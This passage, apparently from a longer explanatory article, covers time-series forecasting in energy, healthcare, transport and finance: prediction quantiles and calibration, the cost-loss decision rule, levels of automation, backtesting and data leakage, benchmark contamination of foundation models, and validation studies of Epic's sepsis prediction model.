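# Time-series forecasts in energy, healthcare, transport and finance: when they should advise and when they may act

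## What is a time-series forecast, and when does it become a decision?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a city's hourly electricity use, a patient's heart rate, the temperature of a train's wheel bearing or a bank's daily trading result. A time-series forecast estimates the next values from past ones, often with the help of other series such as the weather. Grid operators, hospitals, railways and banks all use these forecasts, often to inform a person who then decides what to do. Software can also act on a forecast before anyone has seen it, for example by ordering power or restocking a shelf. Whether it should depends on how accurate the forecast is, how reliable its stated uncertainty is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

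### Forecasts and their uncertainty

Suppose a city's grid operator records electricity demand every hour. At noon on Monday, the operator wants to predict demand at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the operator is predicting, here 30 hours. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so an accuracy figure means little without the horizon.

The simplest forecast is a single number, such as demand of 500 megawatts (MW). An operator can't tell from it whether 530 MW would be a surprise. A predictive distribution shows this by assigning probabilities to the possible values. Forecasters often report it through quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that demand has a 95% probability of staying below. Two quantiles form a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. If the 5% quantile is 465 MW and the 95% quantile is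 535 MW, the 90% prediction interval is 465 to 535 MW. The operator can rely on that 90% only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of its 90% intervals contain the demand that follows.

The same forecast can drive an alarm. Suppose the model predicts 300 MW for 3 a.m., its errors at that hour are typically about 8 MW, and the meters report 260 MW. The 40 MW gap is five times the usual error, so an anomaly detector with its threshold at four times that error raises an alarm, and someone has to find out whether a power line or a meter has failed. Many anomaly detectors consist of a forecast plus a threshold on its error, so they share the forecast's faults. If the model lacks a calendar of public holidays, the detector may flag a quiet holiday morning as a breakdown. *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the French AI company Mistral's announcement of its forecasting models,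 recommends setting alert thresholds from predicted quantiles, so that the tolerated gap is wider at hours when the quantity is hard to predict.

Other detectors do not use a forecast. An autoencoder, for instance, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the readings are unusual. Clustering methods pick out points that lie far from all the others.

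### Time-series foundation models

A classical forecasting method such as ARIMA is usually fitted to one series and learns only from that series' history. A time-series foundation model is a large model trained once on a big and varied collection of series, which users can then apply to new series without retraining. Most of these models cut the history into short stretches called patches, process the patches with a neural network (often a transformer, the type behind language models) and output quantiles for each future step. They are trained to produce these quantiles with a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile in an electricity demand forecast, the penalty is 0.95 for every megawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for every megawatt by which it falls below, so the average penalty is lowest when demand exceeds the forecast one time in twenty.

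The training data can be artificial. *Timestral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's models, describes a first stage of training on artificial series alone and a second on a mix of real and artificial ones. Too much unpredictable variation in the training data widens the forecast ranges even for regular series, while too little makes the model overconfident.

The leading forecasting models change quickly. In September 2026, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) ranked Google's TimesFM-3 first on two public benchmarks, ahead of IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM, Amazon's Chronos-2, Datadog's Toto-2.0, NXAI's TiRex-2 and the company's own t0-beta. A month later, Mistral's Timestral took first place on both, and on a third benchmark where its competitors also included Falcon-2.0. These models are tiny compared with language models. The largest Timestral model has 209 million parameters,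 and Mistral reports that on an ordinary server processor it forecasts a day ahead from three weeks of quarter-hourly data in 140 milliseconds. Computing time therefore rarely prevents a system from acting on a forecast immediately.

### Who receives the output, and how much time they have

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools for its own staff. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large consumers that can change their use at short notice. Both update hourly and look two hours, one day and one week ahead, so an employee who sees a problem coming has between a couple of hours and several days to deal with it. ERCOT is also developing an anomaly detector for market prices. Its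 existing rule-based checks are slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

On a hospital ward, a model can use vital signs and laboratory results to keep a running estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the estimated risk is high, an alert goes to a nurse or doctor, who has perhaps an hour in the worst cases and a few hours in milder ones to examine the patient and start treatment.

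Railways measure the temperature of passing wheel bearings with trackside sensors, since an overheated bearing can fail and derail a train. An extreme reading goes to the train crew, who have minutes to stop. If the temperature rises more slowly from one sensor to the next, the readings can go to an analyst in the railway's offices, who has until the train reaches the next sensor, or a little longer, to decide whether to call the crew.

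A bank's risk managers commonly receive a one-day forecast of trading losses as a quantile, the level that losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. They have until the next day's trading to decide whether to cut positions. For slower decisions, such as how to hedge or how much cash to hold, a finance team may have days or weeks.

### Why a forecast does not settle the action

Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the evaluation of weather forecasts, wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing decisions. Weather forecasters have a simple model of how that happens, the cost-loss rule, which Richardson derives in *Predictability and economic value*. A user can pay a cost C for protection, or go without and suffer a loss L if the bad event occurs. If the event has probability q, going without costs q × L on average, so the rule is to buy protection whenever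 q is greater than C/L.

Suppose the city's operator can reserve standby power for Tuesday evening for 20,000, and a shortage would cost 400,000. The threshold is 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. The city has 530 MW available. The forecast above is a bell-shaped distribution centred on 500 MW, with a 90% interval from 465 to 535 MW, so the probability that demand exceeds 530 MW is about 8%. Without standby power, the expected loss is 8% of 400,000, or 32,000, so the operator should buy it. If the probability were 3%, the expected loss would be 12,000 and the operator should take the risk.

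The single-number forecast would have misled the operator here, because 500 MW is comfortably below 530 MW. The decision depends on the top of the interval. A 5% threshold means buying standby power whenever the 95% quantile of demand exceeds the available supply.

Most of the standby power the operator buys will therefore go unused. When the probability of a shortage is 8%, about 92% of purchases are unnecessary, but each is still the right decision. If shortages threaten on 2 evenings in 100, an operator who never buys pays 8,000 per evening on average, one who always buys pays 20,000, and one with perfect foresight pays 400. Suppose a warning system catches 60% of the shortages and gives a false alarm on 3% of the other evenings. About 70% of its warnings are false, yet an operator who follows them pays roughly 4,000 per evening, which achieves a little over half of the saving that perfect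 foresight would bring. Most of the remaining cost comes from the shortages the system misses.

A factory that would pay 20,000 to avoid a loss of 40,000 has a threshold of 50%, so it can ignore the same forecast of 8%. Probabilities are more useful than a yes/no forecast because they let each user apply their own threshold. Richardson shows this with five-day rain forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts from the yes/no version, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from the centre's ensemble, which runs the weather model many times from slightly different starting points, did better for all users. The few real ratios he lists are low: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners.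 If these are typical, many users should take precautions against events that probably will not happen.

The event being forecast also has to match the decision. Suppose the standby contract covers five evening hours, and the model gives each hour a 2% chance of shortage. The chance of a shortage in at least one of them could be anywhere from 2%, if shortages always hit all five hours together, to 10%, if they never hit more than one. The 5% threshold lies within that range. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM among the models that predict quantiles directly for each future step, and those quantiles don't show how likely shortages are to occur together. A model such as Sundial generates whole possible futures, so a user can estimate the chance by counting how many contain a shortage.

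The rule depends on four assumptions. First, the probabilities must be calibrated. If events to which the model gives a 3% probability occur 8% of the time, the operator will decline protection that was worth buying. Second, L must be the loss that the action prevents, so if standby power would avert only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 10%. Third, the rule assumes that the user cares only about average expense over many cases, which suits a utility making this choice every evening better than a firm that one bad night could bankrupt. Fourth, it treats each case as separate. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for losses that build on one another and for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of forecasts is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding.

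### From decision support to automation

Once the operator has written down the 5% threshold, a computer can apply it. The operator decides separately how much of the work to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. Forecasting is part of the analysis, so a control room can leave it entirely to a model while people still choose every action.

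The choice of action can be automated to different degrees, and one scale has ten levels, though four steps are enough for most purposes. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, then informs people always at level 7, on request at level 8, at its own discretion at level 9 and never at level 10.

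| Step | Levels | What happens when the forecast puts the risk of shortage at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | 1 | The screen shows 8%, and the operator works out what to do |
| The system recommends | 2–5 | The screen proposes buying standby power, and no order goes out until the operator approves |
| The system acts unless vetoed | 6 | The order goes out after ten minutes unless the operator cancels it |
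| The system acts alone | 7–10 | The order goes out at once, and the operator may or may not hear of it |

Decision support ends at level 5 and automation begins at level 6. A level 5 system acts only if the operator approves, while a level 6 system acts unless the operator cancels. If the operator is busy, asleep or looking at something else, the city therefore buys standby power only at level 6. Approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if people have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

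All of these steps are in use or on sale. ERCOT's battery forecasts provide information. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) points out that online shops automatically reorder stock based on demand forecasts. One product can span several steps. In December 2026, the database company InfluxData (2026) announced that customers could feed Chronos-2 forecasts to AI agents, which might recommend shifting an electrical load or trigger the purchase of more data storage before space runs out.

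### What a wrong forecast can do

A forecast can do harm by missing an event or by predicting one that never happens. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues provisionally define harm as wrongly setting back the interests of a person or a group. They draw on a Microsoft framework for technology in general, which lists four kinds of harm: physical or psychological injury; denial of important services such as insurance, housing or credit; infringement of human rights, including privacy and liberty; and erosion of social and democratic structures. A missed case of sepsis falls under injury. Because forecasts mostly concern totals and not individuals, they expect the most common harms to be misallocated resources and damage to whole social systems. Their business example is Target's failed expansion into Canada, which ended with a loss of $2.1 billion and the closure of 133 stores. According to a Google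 data scientist, flawed forecasts contributed to the failure.

They also suggest that such harm attracts little attention because it is often spread so thinly that no one person has much reason to complain. This matters for the cost-loss rule because whoever sets the threshold also chooses whose losses to count. If the 400,000 in the example covers only the operator's own losses, and a shortage would cost households and shops another 600,000, the total loss avoided is 1,000,000 and the operator should buy standby power at any risk above 2%.

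## How should a forecasting model be tested before it is used?

Before a grid operator lets a demand forecast trigger purchases of standby power, it needs some idea of how large the forecast's errors will be next winter. Nobody can measure those errors in advance, so the usual substitute is a backtest, which runs the model on past data and gives it only the information that was available at each moment. Backtests are quick and cheap, but they are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes usually make the model look more accurate than it is. The last test before use should therefore run on live data at the place that will use the model.

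### Replaying the past

Suppose the operator has three years of hourly demand figures. The operator trains the model on the first two years, then forecasts demand 30 hours ahead from noon on the first day of the third year and compares the forecast with actual demand. The operator then moves the starting point, or forecast origin, forward by a day, gives the model the new day's data and repeats the test. By the end of the year, the operator has about 360 errors at the 30-hour horizon, covering heat waves, holidays and ordinary days. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this a rolling-origin evaluation. A test with a single fixed origin yields only one error per series at each horizon, and that error may reflect unusual conditions that week.

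As the origin moves, the tester can let the training data grow (an expanding window) or drop the oldest day each time a new one arrives (a rolling window). Expanding windows suit short series, while rolling windows can help models that cannot distinguish old data from new. The retraining schedule should match the one planned for real use. If the operator will retrain the model once a year, daily retraining in the backtest will probably make it look better than it will be in use.

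In most other areas of machine learning, testers set aside a random fifth or so of the records for the test. With a time series, this places most test records between training records from just before and just after. If demand was 412 MW at 2 p.m. and 420 MW at 4 p.m., guessing 416 MW for 3 p.m. takes no forecasting skill.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a random split can inflate a model's score. The researchers used about 3.9 million readings, one per second, from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker to predict its fuel consumption. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the test data, and negative for anything worse. With a random split, two popular methods built from decision trees scored 0.99 and 0.98. When the same methods learned from the earlier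 readings and predicted the later ones, they scored −0.36 and −0.10. Simple linear models did better on the chronological split than on the random one. Even a physics formula fitted to the ship's data beat the tree-based methods, so a tester who relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong kind of model.

As an exception, Hewamalage and colleagues accept random splits for models that predict only from a fixed number of recent values, as long as the errors show no pattern over time. This is mainly useful when the series is too short for a proper rolling-origin test.

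### Information that arrives too late

The random split is one form of leakage, in which a test relies on information the model would not have in real use. Many others come from preparing the data before splitting it. If a programmer rescales three years of demand by the highest value in the whole series, the training data can contain information about the next winter's peak. Smoothing the whole series has the same effect, because each smoothed value mixes in later ones. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines an easily overlooked case in neural networks, which usually learn from short overlapping windows of a series. If the programmer cuts the windows before splitting the data, the same readings can end up on both sides of the split. The measured errors are then too small, especially at longer horizons.

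Leakage can also occur when a model is tested with data that would not be available when the forecast is needed. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. It can't run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five don't see the forecast until the day it covers. In the operator's backtest, a forecast made at noon on Monday has to use the weather forecast issued by then, not the weather measured on Tuesday. In the icebreaker study, Chittamuru and colleagues replaced the ship's speed through the water, which is known only during the voyage, with speed over ground, the only speed signal available before departure. The share of predictions within 15% of the true value fell from about 90% to 83%, and the lower figure is the relevant one for planning a voyage.

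### A baseline to beat

An operator can judge whether an error of 3% is good only by comparing it with the error of a trivial method. The simplest such method is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, so a fairer comparison is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each step is unpredictable from the past, a model can beat the naive forecast only by luck. Share prices are close to a random walk. Charts are a poor way to judge accuracy, because a naive forecast updated every day follows the true curve one day late and looks very accurate.

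Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 methods, six of them pretrained models, on seven groups of series. Pretrained models came first on five groups. Theta, a statistical method from 2000, came first on hourly Danish electricity data, and on exchange rates the comparison could not distinguish any of the 13 methods from the seasonal naive forecast. The electricity result is limited because it covers 46 series and a single forecast origin, and several pretrained models were statistically level with Theta. Still, it gives an operator no evidence that buying a pretrained model for this job would improve accuracy over Theta.

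The choice of error measure also matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi divided each model's error by the seasonal naive method's error on the training data, a common way to make different series comparable. One Danish series recorded hydroelectric output in an area with almost no hydroelectric plants, so the naive method's error was about a billionth. Dividing by that pushed two models' average scores for the whole group into the millions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the series and based their conclusions on rankings.

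The choice of test data can change which model looks best. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 46% of the models could have passed as the best available if their developers had chosen which four datasets to test them on. Testing a model on the operator's own demand history is better than relying on its public ranking.

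### When a pretrained model has already seen the test

Operators choose the training data for a model they train from scratch, but not for a time-series foundation model, which may already have been trained on the public datasets that are convenient for testing it. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained models and found that all but 6% had been used to train at least one of the models. Some datasets circulate under several names, and one was part of an Australian electricity demand dataset with its values divided by 1,000.

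Exposure varies a lot between models. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with 137 datasets and found overlaps ranging from 9% of the datasets for TimesFM 2.0 to 96% for the first Moirai model. The paper also proposes a way to detect exposure without access to the training data. The auditor briefly retrains the model on the suspect dataset. If the error drops quickly while the model's internal weights barely move, the model was probably already trained on that data. Easy data can produce the same pattern, so the auditor repeats the procedure with similar models that were not trained on the dataset and compares the results.

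Meyer and colleagues summarise a comparison of two versions of Moirai, one of which had trained on 0.1% of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones, and the largest models gained the most. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so exposure to the test data may not explain the whole gap.

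A model can score better on a test even if it has never seen the test series, because its training data may include related series that cover the test period. In an experiment on Madrid's public transport, a model forecast metro ridership without being trained on any metro data. The average error was 439 when the bus, road and train series in the training data stopped before the test period. When they continued through it, the error was 248, or 43% lower, because the same factors affected bus and metro ridership. Meyer and colleagues then forecast the American S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. Of the 484 training series, they extended only seven, all other share indices, past the crash. This lowered the average error up to 1 May by about 12%, with improvements in eight of ten runs, but brought no benefit afterwards. The effect is modest, but commercial models are trained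 on far more series.

Their remedy is to test only on data from after the training cutoff of the newest model in the comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this by starting every forecast on 1 January 2026, and found that the remedy is incomplete. The pretrained models' largest advantage, an error 28% below that of the best classical method, came on weekly Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of the training data of Google's TimesFM. On identical series, the TimesFM models ranked ahead of Amazon's Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia data and by only 0.09 places elsewhere. The effect is small and rests on one kind of data, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi present it as an association. It still suggests that the operator should ask whether a model has trained on electricity demand before relying much on its overall score.

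The strictest test collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody can adjust the settings to fit them. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a public platform that does this for 186 energy series. However, results can take months to arrive, as *fev-bench* (2025) points out. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for the Nordic power grid, mainly tests models on data from after their release, but produces those forecasts once the outcomes are known. The study also uses a scheduled job that issues a 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight, when most of those hours are still to come.

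### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a forecasting model that went into use before outsiders had tested it comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, the leading American vendor of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Reading the test results requires three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.
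- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold score at which the hospital's alarm is set to sound. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models but cannot be used to predict how many alarms will sound.

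The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers finally tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations, its AUROC was 0.63. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of cases, and its specificity was 83%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning 12% of its alarms were right. Hospitals had not noticed the missed cases because a doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time has no way to tally them across patients.

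*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons. This is a form of leakage that a chronological split does not catch. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order is an excellent predictor of sepsis in historical records. Sepsis-3, the standard research definition, requires antibiotics as part of the evidence of infection. On the ward, an alarm that depends on the order warns doctors about an infection they already suspect.

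Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method from version 1, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) in four US health systems that had each adjusted it locally, using data from right after each system switched over. Both versions scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but only version 2 triggered alerts. The researchers discarded scores recorded after sepsis began and, to make the sites comparable, set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

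| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis (base rate) | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per true case, four-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

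Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than version 1, whose AUROC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. But the same alert threshold can perform quite differently from one health system to another. Epic suggests a score of 25 as a starting point for evaluation. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, while at Emory it would catch more than 60% but cause extra false alarms. The model also did better at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is more complex and harder to predict.

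The 60% also leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

### From the base rate to the positive predictive value

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from three numbers in the table. Take 10,000 encounters. With a base rate of 4.1%, 410 of them involve sepsis, and a sensitivity of 0.60 means that the model flags 246. The other 9,590 do not involve sepsis. A specificity of 0.83 means that the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630. That makes 1,876 alarms in all, of which 246 are right:

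246 / (246 + 1,630) ≈ 13%

Patients without sepsis so outnumber those with it that even a moderate false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alarms are more often right because the model wrongly flags only 4% of its patients without sepsis. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would be about 6%. A hospital therefore can't work out how often its alarms will be right from a vendor's AUROC or from another hospital's positive predictive value.

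Whether 13% is good enough depends on the response. Under the cost-loss rule, a nurse's bedside check is worthwhile if it costs less than 13% of the loss it would prevent in a true case. Giving a course of antibiotics to everyone flagged would have to meet the same test, but it costs much more.

### Counting patients and counting scores

The table's last row looks much worse than the row above it, although both describe the same model at the same thresholds. The positive predictive value of 13% to 26% is calculated per patient, and a patient counts as a success if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. The last row is calculated per score. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to evaluate or silence 24 to 69 of them for each correct one.

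How alerts are counted can change how accurate a sepsis model appears. Suppose a patient's score exceeds the threshold for two hours on the first afternoon, then stays below it until sepsis begins two days later. If each patient is counted once, the model caught the case two days early. If each score is counted separately with a four-hour horizon, the model produced eight false alarms on the first day and missed all 16 chances in the last four hours. Counting by patient suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, for which Wong and colleagues found four to eight evaluations per true case over the whole stay. Counting by score is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide whether to respond immediately, and who may start to ignore the alerts if nearly all are false.

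*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting by patient is also biased. The researchers tested version 2, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient but 0.62 when counted by score, and the share of alarms that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The count by patient used a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it left out any false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, which left the model little time to raise a false alarm.

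Other studies report a smaller gap. Wong and colleagues' AUROC by score was 0.75 to 0.86 at the four-hour horizon. The Tufts team used the unadjusted model and compared patients at the same number of hours after admission, which is a harder task. High scores and sepsis are both more common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours raises the AUROC partly because the model distinguishes new arrivals from other patients. The true figure for a given hospital is therefore hard to estimate from published work.

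Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, which also changes the test result. When the Tufts team simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by score fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. A test should therefore include the muting rules that staff will work under.

### Silent running and local tests

In silent running, the model receives live data and produces forecasts on schedule, but nobody who could act on them sees them. This exposes faults that a backtest can miss, such as laboratory results that reach the database hours after their official timestamp. It also prevents the forecasts from influencing the outcomes used to judge them. Once doctors see alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis and can make the model look more accurate than it is. A silent run should take place before anyone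 relies on the model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, then tested it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. For the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can say how well the model predicts it.

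Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they kept only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a similar check, Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but the size of the difference appears to vary from place to place.

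A silent run has to last long enough to include enough cases to measure the model's performance. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases of sepsis. Michigan recorded 1,345 in four months, so it would need about five weeks. A small hospital with 500 encounters a month, 2% of them involving sepsis, would need about three years.

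Many hospitals do not test every model they use. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 62.6% of hospitals using machine learning in 2023 said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 70.7% said so in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports a federal figure of 82% for 2024, which probably includes hospitals that tested only some of their models. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital can answer yes after a fairly superficial check.

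Local testing matters more when the model comes from outside. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025, and that 74% of those with predictive AI had models from their records vendor. An earlier survey of 2,425 hospitals, cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, found that 61% evaluated accuracy locally and that rural hospitals did so less often than well-funded health systems. Rural hospitals also tend to be small, so a silent run would take them longest. Pooling results with similar hospitals would shorten this, but Wong and colleagues' four sites show how much even large health systems can differ.

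## Can a forecast's stated uncertainty be trusted?

The grid operator in the earlier example buys standby power whenever the 95% quantile of demand exceeds the available supply. This rule works only if demand actually stays below that quantile 95% of the time. Most of the leading forecasting models come fairly close on average, but they can still have large errors at particular hours or demand levels. An operator can correct some of these errors with past data, and some correction methods have mathematical guarantees. When conditions can change without warning, the guarantees apply only to long-run averages, not to a single forecast such as tomorrow evening's.

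### Calibration and the pinball loss

Let τ (tau) be a probability such as 0.95. A model's forecasts of the τ-quantile are calibrated if a share τ of outcomes falls at or below them. For N forecasts with predicted quantiles qₙ and outcomes yₙ, this means:

(1/N) × Σ 1{yₙ ≤ qₙ} ≈ τ

The term 1{yₙ ≤ qₙ} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the predicted quantile and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. If the operator issues 200 forecasts of the 95% quantile and demand is at or below the forecast 182 times, the share is 91% and the calibration error is 4 percentage points. Researchers usually average the size of this error over nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The average is 0 for perfect calibration and 50 percentage points at worst.

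Checking each quantile is safer than checking only the interval between two of them. *t0* (2026), the technical report on a forecasting model of that name, points out that an interval can contain the right share of outcomes even when both of its ends are too high or both are too low. If demand exceeded the 95% quantile on 9% of evenings and fell below the 5% quantile on 1%, the 90% interval would have the right coverage, but an operator who planned for the 95% quantile would run short almost twice as often as expected.

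Many forecasting models learn to predict quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ and a predicted quantile q, the loss is τ × (y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when it is below.

Suppose demand exceeds a model's 95% quantile 9% of the time. Raising the quantile by 1 MW lowers the loss by 0.95 on those occasions and raises it by 0.05 on the other 91%, so the average loss falls by about 0.04. Further increases keep lowering the average loss until demand exceeds the quantile only 5% of the time, when the two effects balance. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes a model towards calibration.

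A low pinball loss does not prove that a model is calibrated, however, because the loss also depends on accuracy. For example, two models could both have bell-shaped errors. The first has a typical error (standard deviation) of 21 MW, but demand exceeds its 95% quantile 10% of the time instead of 5%. The second has a typical error of 30 MW and is perfectly calibrated. The average loss is about 2.3 for the first and 3.1 for the second, so the model that understates the risk by half gets the better score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case with blood glucose data. A score based on the pinball loss ranked the classical method ARIMA as the best calibrated, but a direct measure of calibration showed that it was not.

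A good forecast has intervals that are as narrow as possible while still containing the stated share of outcomes. Calibration alone is not enough. If a grid operator reported the same interval for every hour of the year, wide enough to contain 90% of all hourly demand, the interval would be calibrated but too wide to help plan for Tuesday evening.

### Errors that cancel in an average

Suppose the operator forecasts demand for 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day. Demand stays below the 95% quantile on 99% of mornings but only 91% of evenings. The share over all forecasts is exactly 95%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Yet on an evening when the quantile equals the available supply, the risk of a shortage is 9%. Going without standby power that evening has an expected cost of 36,000, while standby power costs 20,000.

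The November 2026 study *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* uses three measures to expose such cancellation:

- The pooled error puts all forecasts together before comparing the observed share with the stated probability. In the example it is 0.
- The horizon-wise error makes the comparison separately for each step of the forecast and then averages the sizes of the errors. In the example it is 4 points.
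- The value-conditioned error also separates forecasts by the value they predict. Among all forecasts that put the 95% quantile near 535 MW, demand should stay below it 95% of the time, and the same should hold among those that put it near 320 MW.

Forecast errors at different hours of the day can largely cancel out when pooled. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the small version of the Moirai model had a pooled error of 0.8 points, but its errors at particular times of day reached 38 points.

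Errors can also depend on the predicted value. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, compared with only about 2% when it predicted low values. Its forecasts were too extreme in both directions, a pattern the study also found for other models and datasets. With the mid-sized Moirai model on daily electricity data, outcomes exceeded the 90% quantile 14% of the time when the predicted quantile was in the lowest fifth, and 5% of the time when it was in the highest fifth. Someone planning around that quantile would run short too often when it was low and pay for too much spare capacity when it was high.

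A perfect forecast can still look miscalibrated. Solar output is zero at night, so a perfect forecast sets all its night-time quantiles to zero, and 100% of outcomes fall at or below the 10% quantile rather than the expected 10%. An operator checking the calibration of a solar forecast should therefore leave out the night hours.

A third kind of cancellation happens over time. Forecast errors tend to be larger in some periods than in others, so a model's intervals can be too narrow for months and too wide for the rest of the year, yet have the right coverage on average. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tracks the coverage of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 over runs of 100 consecutive forecasts of daily bicycle rentals.

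### How well calibrated are time-series foundation models?

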